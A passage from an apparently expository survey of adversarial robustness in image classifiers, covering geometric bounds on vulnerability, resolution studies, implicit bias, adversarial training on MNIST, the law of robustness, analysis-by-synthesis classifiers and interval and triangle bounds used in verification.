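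Testing a digit network with random noise can therefore make it look far more robust than it is. Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large random perturbations on CIFAR-10 barely lowered vulnerability to attacks and substantially reduced accuracy.

### The argument from geometry

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, looked for a limit that applies to every classifier, however anyone trains it. They treated an image as a point in the unit cube, with one dimension per pixel, and each class as a probability density over that cube. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one per class. Consider a class whose region fills at most half the cube, and let U be the highest value its density reaches. With probability at least

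1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

a random image of that class is either misread already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε. The published theorem has 2π in the exponent by mistake. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the corrected form above.

The bound rests on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point outside a set that fills half the volume is close to that set. For example, if each of an image's 784 pixels takes a random value between 0 and 1, the average pixel value typically strays from 0.5 by only 0.01. Suppose a classifier divides the cube of possible images into those with averages above 0.5 and those with averages below it. An image with an average of 0.51 crosses the boundary if every pixel falls by 0.01, an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 × √784 = 0.28.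 All but about 3 in 10,000 of these random images are either on the lower side already or within a distance of 1 from it, although opposite corners of the cube are 28 apart. Other ways of dividing the cube in half cannot keep many more images beyond that distance. For ε = 1 and evenly spread images (U = 1), the theorem guarantees that at least 99.3 per cent of a class is either misclassified already or can be misclassified after a change of ℓ2 size at most 1, whatever the shape of the regions.

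When the number of pixels d quadruples, the distance of 1 stays the same, but each pixel has to change only half as much. The change per pixel needed to fool the classifier therefore shrinks as 1/√d. Random weights lead to the same rate, so measuring vulnerability that grows as √d does not show which explanation is right.

The bound is much weaker under an ℓ∞ budget. The same formula applies, but with ε below 1. At ε = 0.1 it gives a negative number even for evenly spread images, so it guarantees nothing. Some classifiers do resist such changes on most images. If a classifier uses only one pixel and splits the cube where that pixel equals 0.5, an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can push only a fifth of evenly spread images across. Shafahi and colleagues noted that such examples nearly match their bound, so a better proof could not strengthen it much in general.

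The condition on U is harder to satisfy. U can only be near 1 if the images of a class look like evenly spread noise. If each of 784 pixels instead used only half of its range within a class, with all combinations equally likely, the class would fill 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, about 10⁻²³⁶, and U would be about 10²³⁶. The bound would then guarantee nothing for ε below about 13, which is nearly half the distance between opposite corners. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an undefended digit network needed a change of only 1.36 on average. Real digits are much more restricted than this, and a single pixel that is blank in every image of a class makes U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to each pixel to give the class some volume, but that volume is so small that U remains enormous.

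### Digits with more pixels

Shafahi and colleagues used MNIST to separate the effect of pixel count from that of image content. They replaced each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels, so b = 2 gives a 56 × 56 image and b = 4 gives 112 × 112. They proved that every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable at ℓ2 distance ε for at least a given share of a class if and only if every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable at distance bε for at least that share.

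The proof builds a classifier for one size out of a classifier for the other:

- To read an ordinary digit with a 56 × 56 classifier, copy each pixel into a 2 × 2 block first. A change of size ε to the small image becomes one of size 2ε, because each squared change now counts four times. If no classifier of small digits can withstand ε, the 56 × 56 classifier cannot withstand 2ε.
- To read an enlarged digit with a 28 × 28 classifier, average each block first. A change of size 2ε to the large image becomes one of size ε or less. If no classifier of large digits can withstand 2ε, the 28 × 28 classifier cannot withstand ε.

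A distance of 2ε spread over four times as many pixels is the same change per pixel, so the enlargement does not change the robustness of the best possible classifier. Under an ℓ∞ budget, copying and averaging do not increase the largest change to any pixel, so the limit on robustness stays at the same ε. In the geometric bound, the growth of the density bound U exactly cancels the effect of the extra dimensions.

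Without adversarial training, however, networks trained on the enlarged digits were far easier to fool than networks trained on ordinary ones. With adversarial training, the curve of vulnerability against ℓ2 distance became twice as wide each time the side of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. Shafahi and colleagues suspected from this that their adversarially trained networks were operating near the fundamental limit. The scaling alone does not show this, because any 28 × 28 classifier, even a poor one, produces the same doubling when it runs on block averages of the enlarged images. The measurements also came from PGD, an attack that can miss adversarial examples.

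Another comparison held the number of inputs almost constant. An MNIST image enlarged to 56 × 56 has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 colour photograph has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the number of inputs cannot explain the difference. Shafahi and colleagues attributed it to the greater variety of photographs, which fill more of the cube and so have a smaller U. This is plausible, but they did not measure U for either dataset.

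### Photographs at four resolutions

Copied pixels are artificial, since a real image with more pixels also shows finer detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three datasets, none of them digits:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 kinds of dish.
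- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by 10 image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

At each image size they trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pre-trained image encoder. They trained four versions of each kind, one with no defence and one each with adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. Three datasets and four image sizes brought the total to 192 networks. For every image that a network classified correctly, they ran a gradient attack without an effective size limit and looked for the smallest change that altered the answer. They then recorded the mean squared change that was enough for the attack to succeed on 90 per cent of those images.

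The table gives the square root of that figure in grey levels (out of 255) for the most robust of the 16 networks at each size.

| Pixels a side | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side reduced the mean squared change the attack needed by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB. The same trend appeared at other success rates. The large drop on VegSeed between 64 and 128 pixels coincides with a change in the most robust network, from EfficientNet at 64 to ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. On Food-30 the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at all four sizes, so that row doesn't involve a change of network.

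The side of the image, and therefore √d, grew by a factor of 6.25. If the change per pixel shrank as 1/√d, it would have fallen by the same factor. It fell by a factor of 2.4 on Food-30, 3.9 on VegSeed and 4.7 on ResynthDB, so the total ℓ2 distance rose on all three datasets (on Food-30, from about 2.0 to 5.2). Networks are easier to fool on large images in the sense that each pixel needs to change less, but fooling these networks took a larger change overall.

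Some undefended networks deteriorated faster as the number of pixels grew. On ResynthDB, fooling the undefended ResNet-50 took a typical change of 0.67 grey levels per pixel value at 64 pixels a side and 0.06 at 400. Rounding to whole grey levels when saving the image might erase a change that small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is strongest on ResynthDB because the network has to rely on weak cues to identify the generator.

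They also tested attacks designed to produce a particular wrong class. Against the most robust networks, these attacks needed between 2.2 and 3.9 times the mean squared change, averaged over target classes, of an attack that can produce any wrong class. This ratio fell as images got larger on VegSeed and Food-30, but not steadily on ResynthDB. They proved that the extra change needed should vanish in the limit of many dimensions, assuming that the density is bounded and every class keeps a fixed minimum share of the cube.

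### How little space a class occupies

The same study estimated how close real classes come to the bounded density that the geometric argument requires. For each class, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues aligned a box with the directions in which the images vary most and made it just large enough to contain them all. They wrote its volume as exp(−λd), so λ measures how tightly the class is packed per dimension. If the density limit U stayed bounded as the number of pixels grew, λ would have to shrink towards zero.

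As image size increased from 32 to 96 pixels a side, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 on VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 on Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 on ResynthDB. In the invented class whose pixels each use half their range, λ would be 0.69 at every size. A colour image 32 pixels a side has 3,072 values, so VegSeed's average of 0.80 at that size corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube's volume.

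With a density that high, the geometric bound guarantees nothing unless the mean squared change exceeds about λ/π. For VegSeed at 32 pixels a side, that means a typical change to every pixel value of half the full range. Attacks succeeded with mean squared changes of roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ or less, for which the bound is negative, so the theorem is correct but provides no information about these images.

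The volume estimates are rough. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and the original classes had far too few images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore generated at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. Variants of one photograph differ less than new photographs would, so the boxes could be too small in many directions. But the bound fails by such a wide margin that even a large error in λ would not change that.

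### When a robust classifier can exist

Robust classification usually requires at least one class to have most of its images in a small volume. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved this for images in a ball of radius 1. If some classifier has an error of at most δ under ℓ2 changes of size ε, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its images inside a set of volume at most C·exp(−εd). Here C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. They call such a class concentrated. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a property of the surrounding space.

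A safe image needs a margin of ε on all sides, and in many dimensions that margin takes up nearly all of the volume. Shrinking a ball's radius from 1 to 0.9 leaves 0.9⁷⁸⁴ of its volume in 784 dimensions, or about 10⁻³⁶. The smallest ball around the cube of digit images has a radius of 14, and a tenth of that radius is an ℓ2 change of 1.4. This is close to the average change Carlini and Wagner used to fool their network.

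Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set, and no classifier could tell them apart. Pal and colleagues therefore also required the classes to be separated. Suppose at least a share 1 − δ of each class's images lie in that class's own set, and at most a share γ lie within distance 2ε of another class's set. Then a classifier exists whose error under changes of size ε is at most δ + γ. One can build it by extending each class's set by ε in every direction, removing the overlaps, and assigning what remains to that class. The distance is 2ε because each of two neighbouring classes needs its own margin of ε.

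They also constructed an example on a sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved another of their bounds. One class is concentrated so densely around a single point that U is infinite, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The bound guarantees nothing in this case, and a flat boundary classifies both classes robustly. This is consistent with Shafahi and colleagues' result, which assumes a bounded density.

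Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists under a certain condition, but they do not provide a practical way to find one. Checking the condition would also require knowing how far apart the classes are, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable for real images. For digits, there is more direct evidence that robust classifiers exist. Some networks have certified accuracies above 90 per cent at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, so adversarial examples within those budgets are avoidable for most test digits.

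### What remains unexplained

Adversarial training removed the effect of image size when the extra pixels were copies, but not when they added real detail. Finer detail may give a network more weak cues, which improve its ordinary accuracy but are easy to disturb. The training may also have differed, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as the network gave a wrong answer. If smaller changes per pixel are enough to fool a network on large images, their networks for large images were trained on smaller changes.

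Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels a side and at reduced sizes. Vulnerability again grew with size, but adversarial training gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs. This earlier result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one from 2026, because the 2026 study compared the most robust network at each size without holding ordinary accuracy constant. Its networks for small images were typically less accurate, so which size looks safer can depend on how much accuracy one is willing to give up.

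The CLIP results complicate any explanation based on the number of values the classifier itself receives. Every image was resized to 224 × 224 pixels before it reached CLIP's encoder, whose weights stayed fixed throughout the study. On Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended CLIP network still fell from 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ for images 64 pixels a side to 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ for images 400 pixels a side. The attacker could alter more values in the larger images, but those images also contained more detail, so this comparison cannot separate the two causes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the architecture is mainly responsible.

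None of these theories predicts how robust a particular digit network will be. Every network for standard MNIST images has 784 inputs, yet at ε = 0.3 an undefended one can lose nearly all its accuracy while another provably classifies more than 90% of digits correctly. The difference must come from how the networks use the pixels, which depends on their design and training.

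## What ordinary and adversarial training make a digit network learn

Training sets a network's weights by correcting its mistakes on the training digits. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could, so a network can classify them all correctly while its response to other kinds of change stays close to what its random starting weights produced. Adversarial training corrects some of these responses by using altered digits, but it makes the network resistant mainly to the kind of change used in training.

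### Weights that the training digits leave alone

Gradient descent updates the weights of a first-layer neuron by adding or subtracting multiples of the training images. If a corner pixel is blank in every training image, these multiples are all zero there, and the pixel's weight keeps its random initial value however long training lasts. The weight has no effect on ordinary digits, but an attacker can exploit it by inking the pixel. The same is true of the weights' component along any direction in pixel space perpendicular to all the training images. For example, training doesn't change the differences between weights within a block of copied pixels.

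MNIST digits vary very little in most directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. On MNIST, 86 directions account for 90 per cent of the variance and 153 for 95 per cent, so the other 631 account for only 5 per cent.

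They then proved what unused directions do to a simplified network. It has one hidden layer of m ReLUs and a single output N(x), whose sign gives the class. The training images lie exactly in a linear subspace with ℓ directions outside it. Training adjusts only the first layer, whose initial weights have variance 1/d. If k neurons are active at an image x in the subspace, the output's slope at x in the outside directions is at least

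√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For ℓ = 631, d = 784 and half of the neurons active, the slope is at least 0.45 per unit of ℓ2 distance, and a companion upper bound limits it to 0.90. At a slope of 0.45, an output of 1 would fall to zero within a distance of 2.2, provided that the slope stayed the same along the way.

Since the slope may change, a second theorem constructs the adversarial example directly. It adds up the parts of the neurons' weight vectors that lie outside the subspace, with signs that push the output towards the other class. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so these parts hardly interfere with each other. A change of size at most

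8√2 · N(x) · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

then flips the answer, where k′ is the number of active neurons that favour the other class. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every image in the subspace.

This second theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). With 784 pixels, that limits the network to three hidden neurons, even if nearly every direction is unused. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a technical limitation of their proof. The theorem also ignores the valid pixel range, so the perturbation may require pixels lighter than blank paper. Real digits lie only approximately on a flat subspace, and whether the result extends to curved sets of images is an open problem. The theorems therefore identify a mechanism but don't measure how vulnerable a real digit network is.

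An experiment on digits supports this mechanism. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto its 32 leading directions, trained three-layer networks on the projected images and attacked 200 images with PGD. When they shrank the first layer's initial weights, attacks needed larger changes to fool the networks, both when they could use any direction and when they could use only directions outside those 32. Attacks confined to the 32 directions needed about the same change as before, so leftover random weights cause only part of the vulnerability.

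A penalty on large weights also helps because it multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the step size and λ is the penalty's strength. In the simplified network with ηλ = 0.0001, the slope outside the subspace would fall below 1/28 after about 37,000 steps.

### Why training settles on a fragile solution

Many different networks classify a training set perfectly, and gradient descent tends towards some of them more than others, which is called its implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied this bias in networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Earlier theory had shown that once such a network fits its data, training with very small steps moves the weights, apart from their overall scale, towards a solution that meets certain optimality conditions. These are the conditions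 for minimizing the sum of squared weights while keeping the output at least 1 on one class and at most −1 on the other.

In a linear classifier, small weights mean a gentle slope, and so a boundary far from the data. Vardi and colleagues proved that in a two-layer network the same preference can bring the boundary close. Suppose that a training set has 200 images, 100 in each class, all at right angles to each other and 28 units from the origin, so that any two are 40 apart. (The example is invented.) At least two networks fit it:

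- The first has one neuron per image, which responds to that image and stays off for the other 199. Flipping any answer takes an ℓ2 change of more than 7. The squared weights and biases add up to about 401.
- The second has one neuron per class, which responds to the sum of that class's images. An ℓ2 change of 2 is enough to flip any answer. The squared weights add up to about 2.3.

A preference for small weights strongly favours the second network. For all 200 images, the change that flips this network's answer lies along the line between the two class averages, with opposite signs for the two classes.

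The general theorem covers n training images with a reasonable share in each class. A single change of size proportional to √(d/n) flips the network's answer on all of them, whatever its width or initial weights. The direction of the change depends only on the training data, so the same change fools every two-layer network that training might produce. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples transfer.

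The theorem does not apply directly to MNIST. In 784 dimensions it covers at most 261 images, a limit reached only when the images are exactly at right angles to one another. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, most of which have ink in the same central pixels. Vardi and colleagues extended the proof to larger datasets in which few images sit exactly at the margin. They also found in experiments that moving images in the predicted direction changed almost every label, even when images far outnumbered dimensions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the work to clustered data, where the same bias leads to networks that generalise well but are still easy to fool.

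### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for all the weights, and E is the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the attacked images. For each batch of digits, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from one random start and updated the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data. With 40 PGD steps, each update needs about 40 extra gradient computations.

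This update might not reduce the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the maximum. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because a ReLU network isn't smooth everywhere and PGD may miss the true maximum. In practice, the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

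The main MNIST network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons. Adversarial training at ε = 0.3 lowered its accuracy on clean digits by only 0.4 percentage points, to 98.8 per cent. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 95.6 per cent of digits under FGSM and 89.3 per cent under the strongest PGD attack.

Using FGSM instead of PGD for the inner step gave no such protection at this budget. The network learned to recognise the narrow range of altered images that FGSM produces, but it classified ordinary digits poorly and had no resistance to PGD.

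### What the robust network does with pixels

Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of the trained network and found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it passed on a rescaled copy of the image after a threshold:

ReLU(αx − β)

The filter's output is zero for any pixel below β/α. If that threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.3, a pixel that starts below 0.2 gives zero before and after any allowed change. Most pixels in a digit image are blank, so the filter blocks the attacker's changes to them before they reach the rest of the network. It probably also removes much of the effect of leftover random weights, since many of the directions in which digit images never vary involve pixels that are normally blank.

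Changes to inked pixels still affect the filter's output. Fading a pixel from full ink to 0.7 reduces the output from 0.5α to 0.2α, and the later layers have to tolerate that change. The second layer's weights were sparser and covered a wider range than in the undefended network. The constants added to the ten final scores were also very uneven, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack and the network had learned to predict them less readily.

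Thresholding suits MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels. But when Mądry and colleagues built thresholds into networks by hand and trained them without attacks, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image, so thresholds alone do not explain the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

### How large a robust network has to be

Mądry and colleagues also varied the network's size, starting with 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 neurons and repeatedly doubling all three. Most of the weights are in the fully connected layer, which has 7 × 7 × 4 × 64 = 12,544 at the smallest size. Each doubling quadruples that number.

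Small networks learned to read clean digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they ended up giving the same answer for every image. No attack can change a constant answer, and it is right about a tenth of the time. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read from the published graph that accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to about 90 per cent at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95 per cent at roughly 3 million. Training failed below a certain size in this experiment, but a small network with robust weights could still exist.

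Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, in contrast, does concern what can exist. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. Consider n noisy examples with d inputs each, and a family of functions with p parameters of moderate size. With high probability, any function in the family that fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

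√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the noise. Fitting n labels takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d takes about nd.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. Suppose that the labels are random and equal to 1 or −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L can't be near 1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. One of the two shares must be smaller than about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

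exp(p − nd/L²)

which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p. The bound is close to the best possible, because placing a smooth bump at each training point fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters and a bounded slope.

### Does the law apply to MNIST?

With n = 60,000 and d = 784, the product nd is 47 million, about 15 times the size of the largest network in the experiment. Bubeck and Sellke argued that the relevant dimension is smaller, because digits fill only a small part of pixel space. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 would require 1 to 10 million parameters. They compared this range with the 200,000 to 3 million parameters at which robust networks appeared, and with the old rule of one parameter per example, which they said gives on the order of 10,000. They called the comparison "highly speculative".

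It is weak evidence for the law, because both ranges span a factor of ten or more and the jump to 90 per cent happened at a fifth of the lowest predicted size. A jump at that size does not contradict the theorem, since a smaller network may have a larger Lipschitz constant. The theorem also does not set a minimum size for resisting a given ε. Tjeng and colleagues' network of 400 neurons, with just under 200,000 weights, withstands the smaller ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on about 90 per cent of test digits.

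The assumptions fit digits poorly in several ways:

- The theorem requires noisy labels, but people agree on nearly every MNIST digit. Bubeck and Sellke suggested treating the few per cent of digits that good networks misread as the noise. Without noise, the family could contain a smooth classifier that makes no mistakes, and no lower bound on size would hold.
- It limits ℓ2 changes and concerns the fit to training data. The experiment used ℓ∞ changes and measured accuracy on test data.
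- It needs isoperimetry, or a mixture of distributions that each have it, and nobody has established this for handwritten digits.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the third assumption, isoperimetry. Peter (2026) explains in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* that the resulting bound is only about √(n/p), without the factor d. For 60,000 digits and 3 million parameters that is 0.14, which gives no reason to want a larger network. Peter keeps the factor d under weaker conditions than isoperimetry, including one that allows large deviations to be more common. He also allows networks with several outputs and classes that are concentrated to different degrees, which suits the ten kinds of digit. All of his versions still need noisy labels.

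The Lipschitz constant is also a poor measure for classifiers, because scaling up all ten scores raises it without changing any answer. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (*The Price of Robustness*, 2026) instead used the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest point where the answer changes. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the regions, they proved that if a classifier fits its training data better than any classifier in its family can fit new data, this average distance is at most about √(p/nd). A network with about as many parameters as training images must therefore be fragile, and keeping the distance from shrinking again takes about nd parameters. The result assumes that no classifier in the family is perfect, which serves the same purpose as assuming label noise.

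In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, related measures of stability increased with network width, as did test accuracy. Vardi and colleagues, however, found that width did not affect the size of the change that flipped their networks' answers. The two findings are compatible because the average distance to the decision boundary can grow while a change in one particular direction remains just as effective at flipping the answer.

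Extra parameters may be needed for a robust network to exist, but they do not ensure that training finds it. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues holds for ordinary training at any width, so adding neurons alone does not lead to a robust solution in their setting. Peter cites similar results for other models, including one that stays fragile at every size.

### A network robust in only one norm

Schott and colleagues tested the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and found four faults:

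- It had overfitted to the ℓ∞ norm and remained vulnerable in others.
- It gave confident answers to unrecognisable images. Starting from random noise, gradient steps could produce a meaningless pattern that it classified as a chosen digit with a probability above 90 per cent.
- Simple rounding of each pixel to black or white achieved much of the same robustness.
- The smallest changes that fooled it made little sense to people. They were visible but did not make the image look like another digit.

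The overfitting is clearest in the ℓ0 norm, which counts the pixels an attack changes without limiting how much each one changes. For half of the test images, changing at most 4 pixels fooled the adversarially trained network, compared with 9 for the undefended network. Thresholding filters may be the reason, since a pixel pushed well past the threshold counts as ink, and the training attacks did not include such large changes.

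In the ℓ2 norm, Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy against PGD at a budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which relies only on the network's decisions, and found a median adversarial perturbation of only 1.4. The thresholds probably explain this gap too, because a pixel below the threshold has a slope of zero, which gives gradient attacks no information about what happens above it. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the network read 35 per cent of digits correctly, against 8 per cent for the undefended one, so adversarial training had helped a little in this norm.

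One possible remedy is to train against several kinds of attack at once. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to one kind of change necessarily reduces robustness to another. They also trained MNIST networks against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together (an ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all pixel changes). These networks reached only about 50 per cent accuracy under attack, which they attributed to gradient masking during training.

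### Reading a digit by trying to draw it

Schott and colleagues proposed a different kind of classifier, which they called analysis by synthesis (ABS). It contains ten generative models, one per digit. Each is a variational autoencoder, a network trained to produce images of its digit from a short list of numbers, z. To classify an image x, ABS looks for the z with which each model reproduces x best. The score of digit c is, apart from a constant,

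max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / 2σ² − K(z) ]

where G_c(z) is the image that model c draws, σ sets how much a mismatch matters, and K(z) is a penalty for unusual values of z. The answer is the digit with the highest score. If all ten models reproduce the image badly, ABS gives the digits nearly equal probabilities, which keeps it from being confident about noise. The search tries 8,000 random values of z for each digit and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, so classifying one image takes more than 80,000 drawings.

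This design limits how fast the scores can change. An ℓ2 change of size ε alters the distance between x and any drawing by at most ε. Suppose the best drawing of a 7 is 3 units from the image and the best drawing of a 1 is 5 units away. Ignoring the penalty K, no change smaller than 1 unit can make the drawing of a 1 fit better than the drawing of a 7. By this reasoning, Schott and colleagues calculated an average safe distance of 0.69 over the test set. The calculation assumes the search finds the best drawing each time, so it is not a strict certificate.

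They compared ABS with a version that first rounds each pixel to black or white (binary ABS), an undefended convolutional network, a similar network that also rounds pixels, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. For each image they kept the most successful of many attacks. In the table, "median" is the size of change that fools the model on half of the images. The percentages are accuracies under attack at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and an ℓ0 budget of 12 pixels.

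| Model | Clean (%) | ℓ2 median | ℓ2 (%) | ℓ∞ median | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ0 median | ℓ0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1 | 1.1 | 8 | 0.08 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| With rounding | 98.5 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.34 | 64 | 11 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 1.5 | 53 | 0.19 | 22 | 10 | 34 |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8 | 1.4 | 35 | 0.34 | 88 | 4 | 0 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0 | 1.3 | 39 | 0.44 | 77 | 36 | 82 |
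| ABS | 99.0 | 2.3 | 80 | 0.23 | 8 | 22 | 78 |

No model is best in all three norms. ABS leads in ℓ2 but loses nearly all its accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Rounding each pixel to blank or inked fixes this but weakens ABS in ℓ2, probably because a change of 0.5 or less can now switch a pixel from fully blank to fully inked.

The ℓ∞ ranking depends on the perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network is ahead at 0.3, the budget it was trained on, but at 0.34 half of its answers are wrong. Binary ABS doesn't get half wrong until 0.44. The network with rounding has the same median as the adversarially trained one but is 24 percentage points less accurate at 0.3, so the claim that rounding does nearly as well holds only for the median.

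All of these accuracies are upper bounds, and those for ABS are the least certain. Its search for the best drawing makes exact gradients hard to obtain, so Schott and colleagues estimated them numerically. They also designed an attack for ABS that moves the image step by step towards the best drawing of another digit. The changes that fooled ABS often made the image look partway between two digits, as one would expect if ABS relied on the shape of the strokes. But the median ℓ2 change that fooled ABS was more than three times its average calculated safe distance, so a better attack could succeed with a smaller change. The method has not scaled well either, since a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54 per cent of test photographs correctly.

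## Fast bounds on what a network can output

The accuracies of ABS and its rivals under attack are only upper bounds. A guarantee needs a lower bound on the margin that holds for every allowed image. Incomplete verifiers compute one by replacing the network with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every output the network can produce and usually others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a relaxation may include neuron values that no image can produce, but must include every value that an image can produce. A negative bound is inconclusive because it may come from the values that no image can produce.

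### Intervals

The cheapest bound keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron. Suppose the inputs to a linear layer have centres c and half-widths r, so that input i lies between cᵢ − rᵢ and cᵢ + rᵢ. The outputs z = Wx + b then have

centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The formula adds up the largest effect that each input can have through its weight. A ReLU then turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Alternating these two rules from the pixels to the scores is called interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation, and takes about as much work as classifying two images.

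The computed range of each neuron in the first layer is exact. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the range's half-width is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and an attacker can reach that limit by moving each pixel by ε according to the sign of its weight, as FGSM does. Errors begin in the second layer, where the formula allows every first-layer neuron to take its worst value at the same time, even though there may be no single image that produces all of those values.

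A network with two inputs is enough to show this. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

Both sums have centre 0 and half-width 2, so h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This bound is too loose to prove that the margin is positive, although its true minimum is 0.5. h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1. The two ranges don't record this shared dependence on x₂, so the calculation combines two worst cases that cannot occur together.

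In a deep network these errors multiply. For an untrained digit network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons and random weights of the usual size, a budget of 0.1 gives interval half-widths of about 3.2 for the first set of sums, 25 for the second and 140 for the scores, ignoring the limits of the pixel range. A first-order estimate of how far an attack can move a score is only about 2.2. Most of the 200 effects that reach a neuron cancel in the real network, but interval arithmetic adds them all at full size.

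### Triangles

A tighter relaxation keeps a link between a ReLU's input z and its output h. It starts from a range [l, u] for z, which can come from intervals or from a better method. If l is at least 0, then h = z, and if u is at most 0, then h = 0. Both cases are linear, so the verifier can treat them exactly. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation, and the triangle relaxation replaces its bent graph with three constraints:

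h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together the three lines enclose the smallest convex region that contains the graph.

In the example, both sums run from −2 to 2, so the upper lines are h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding them gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

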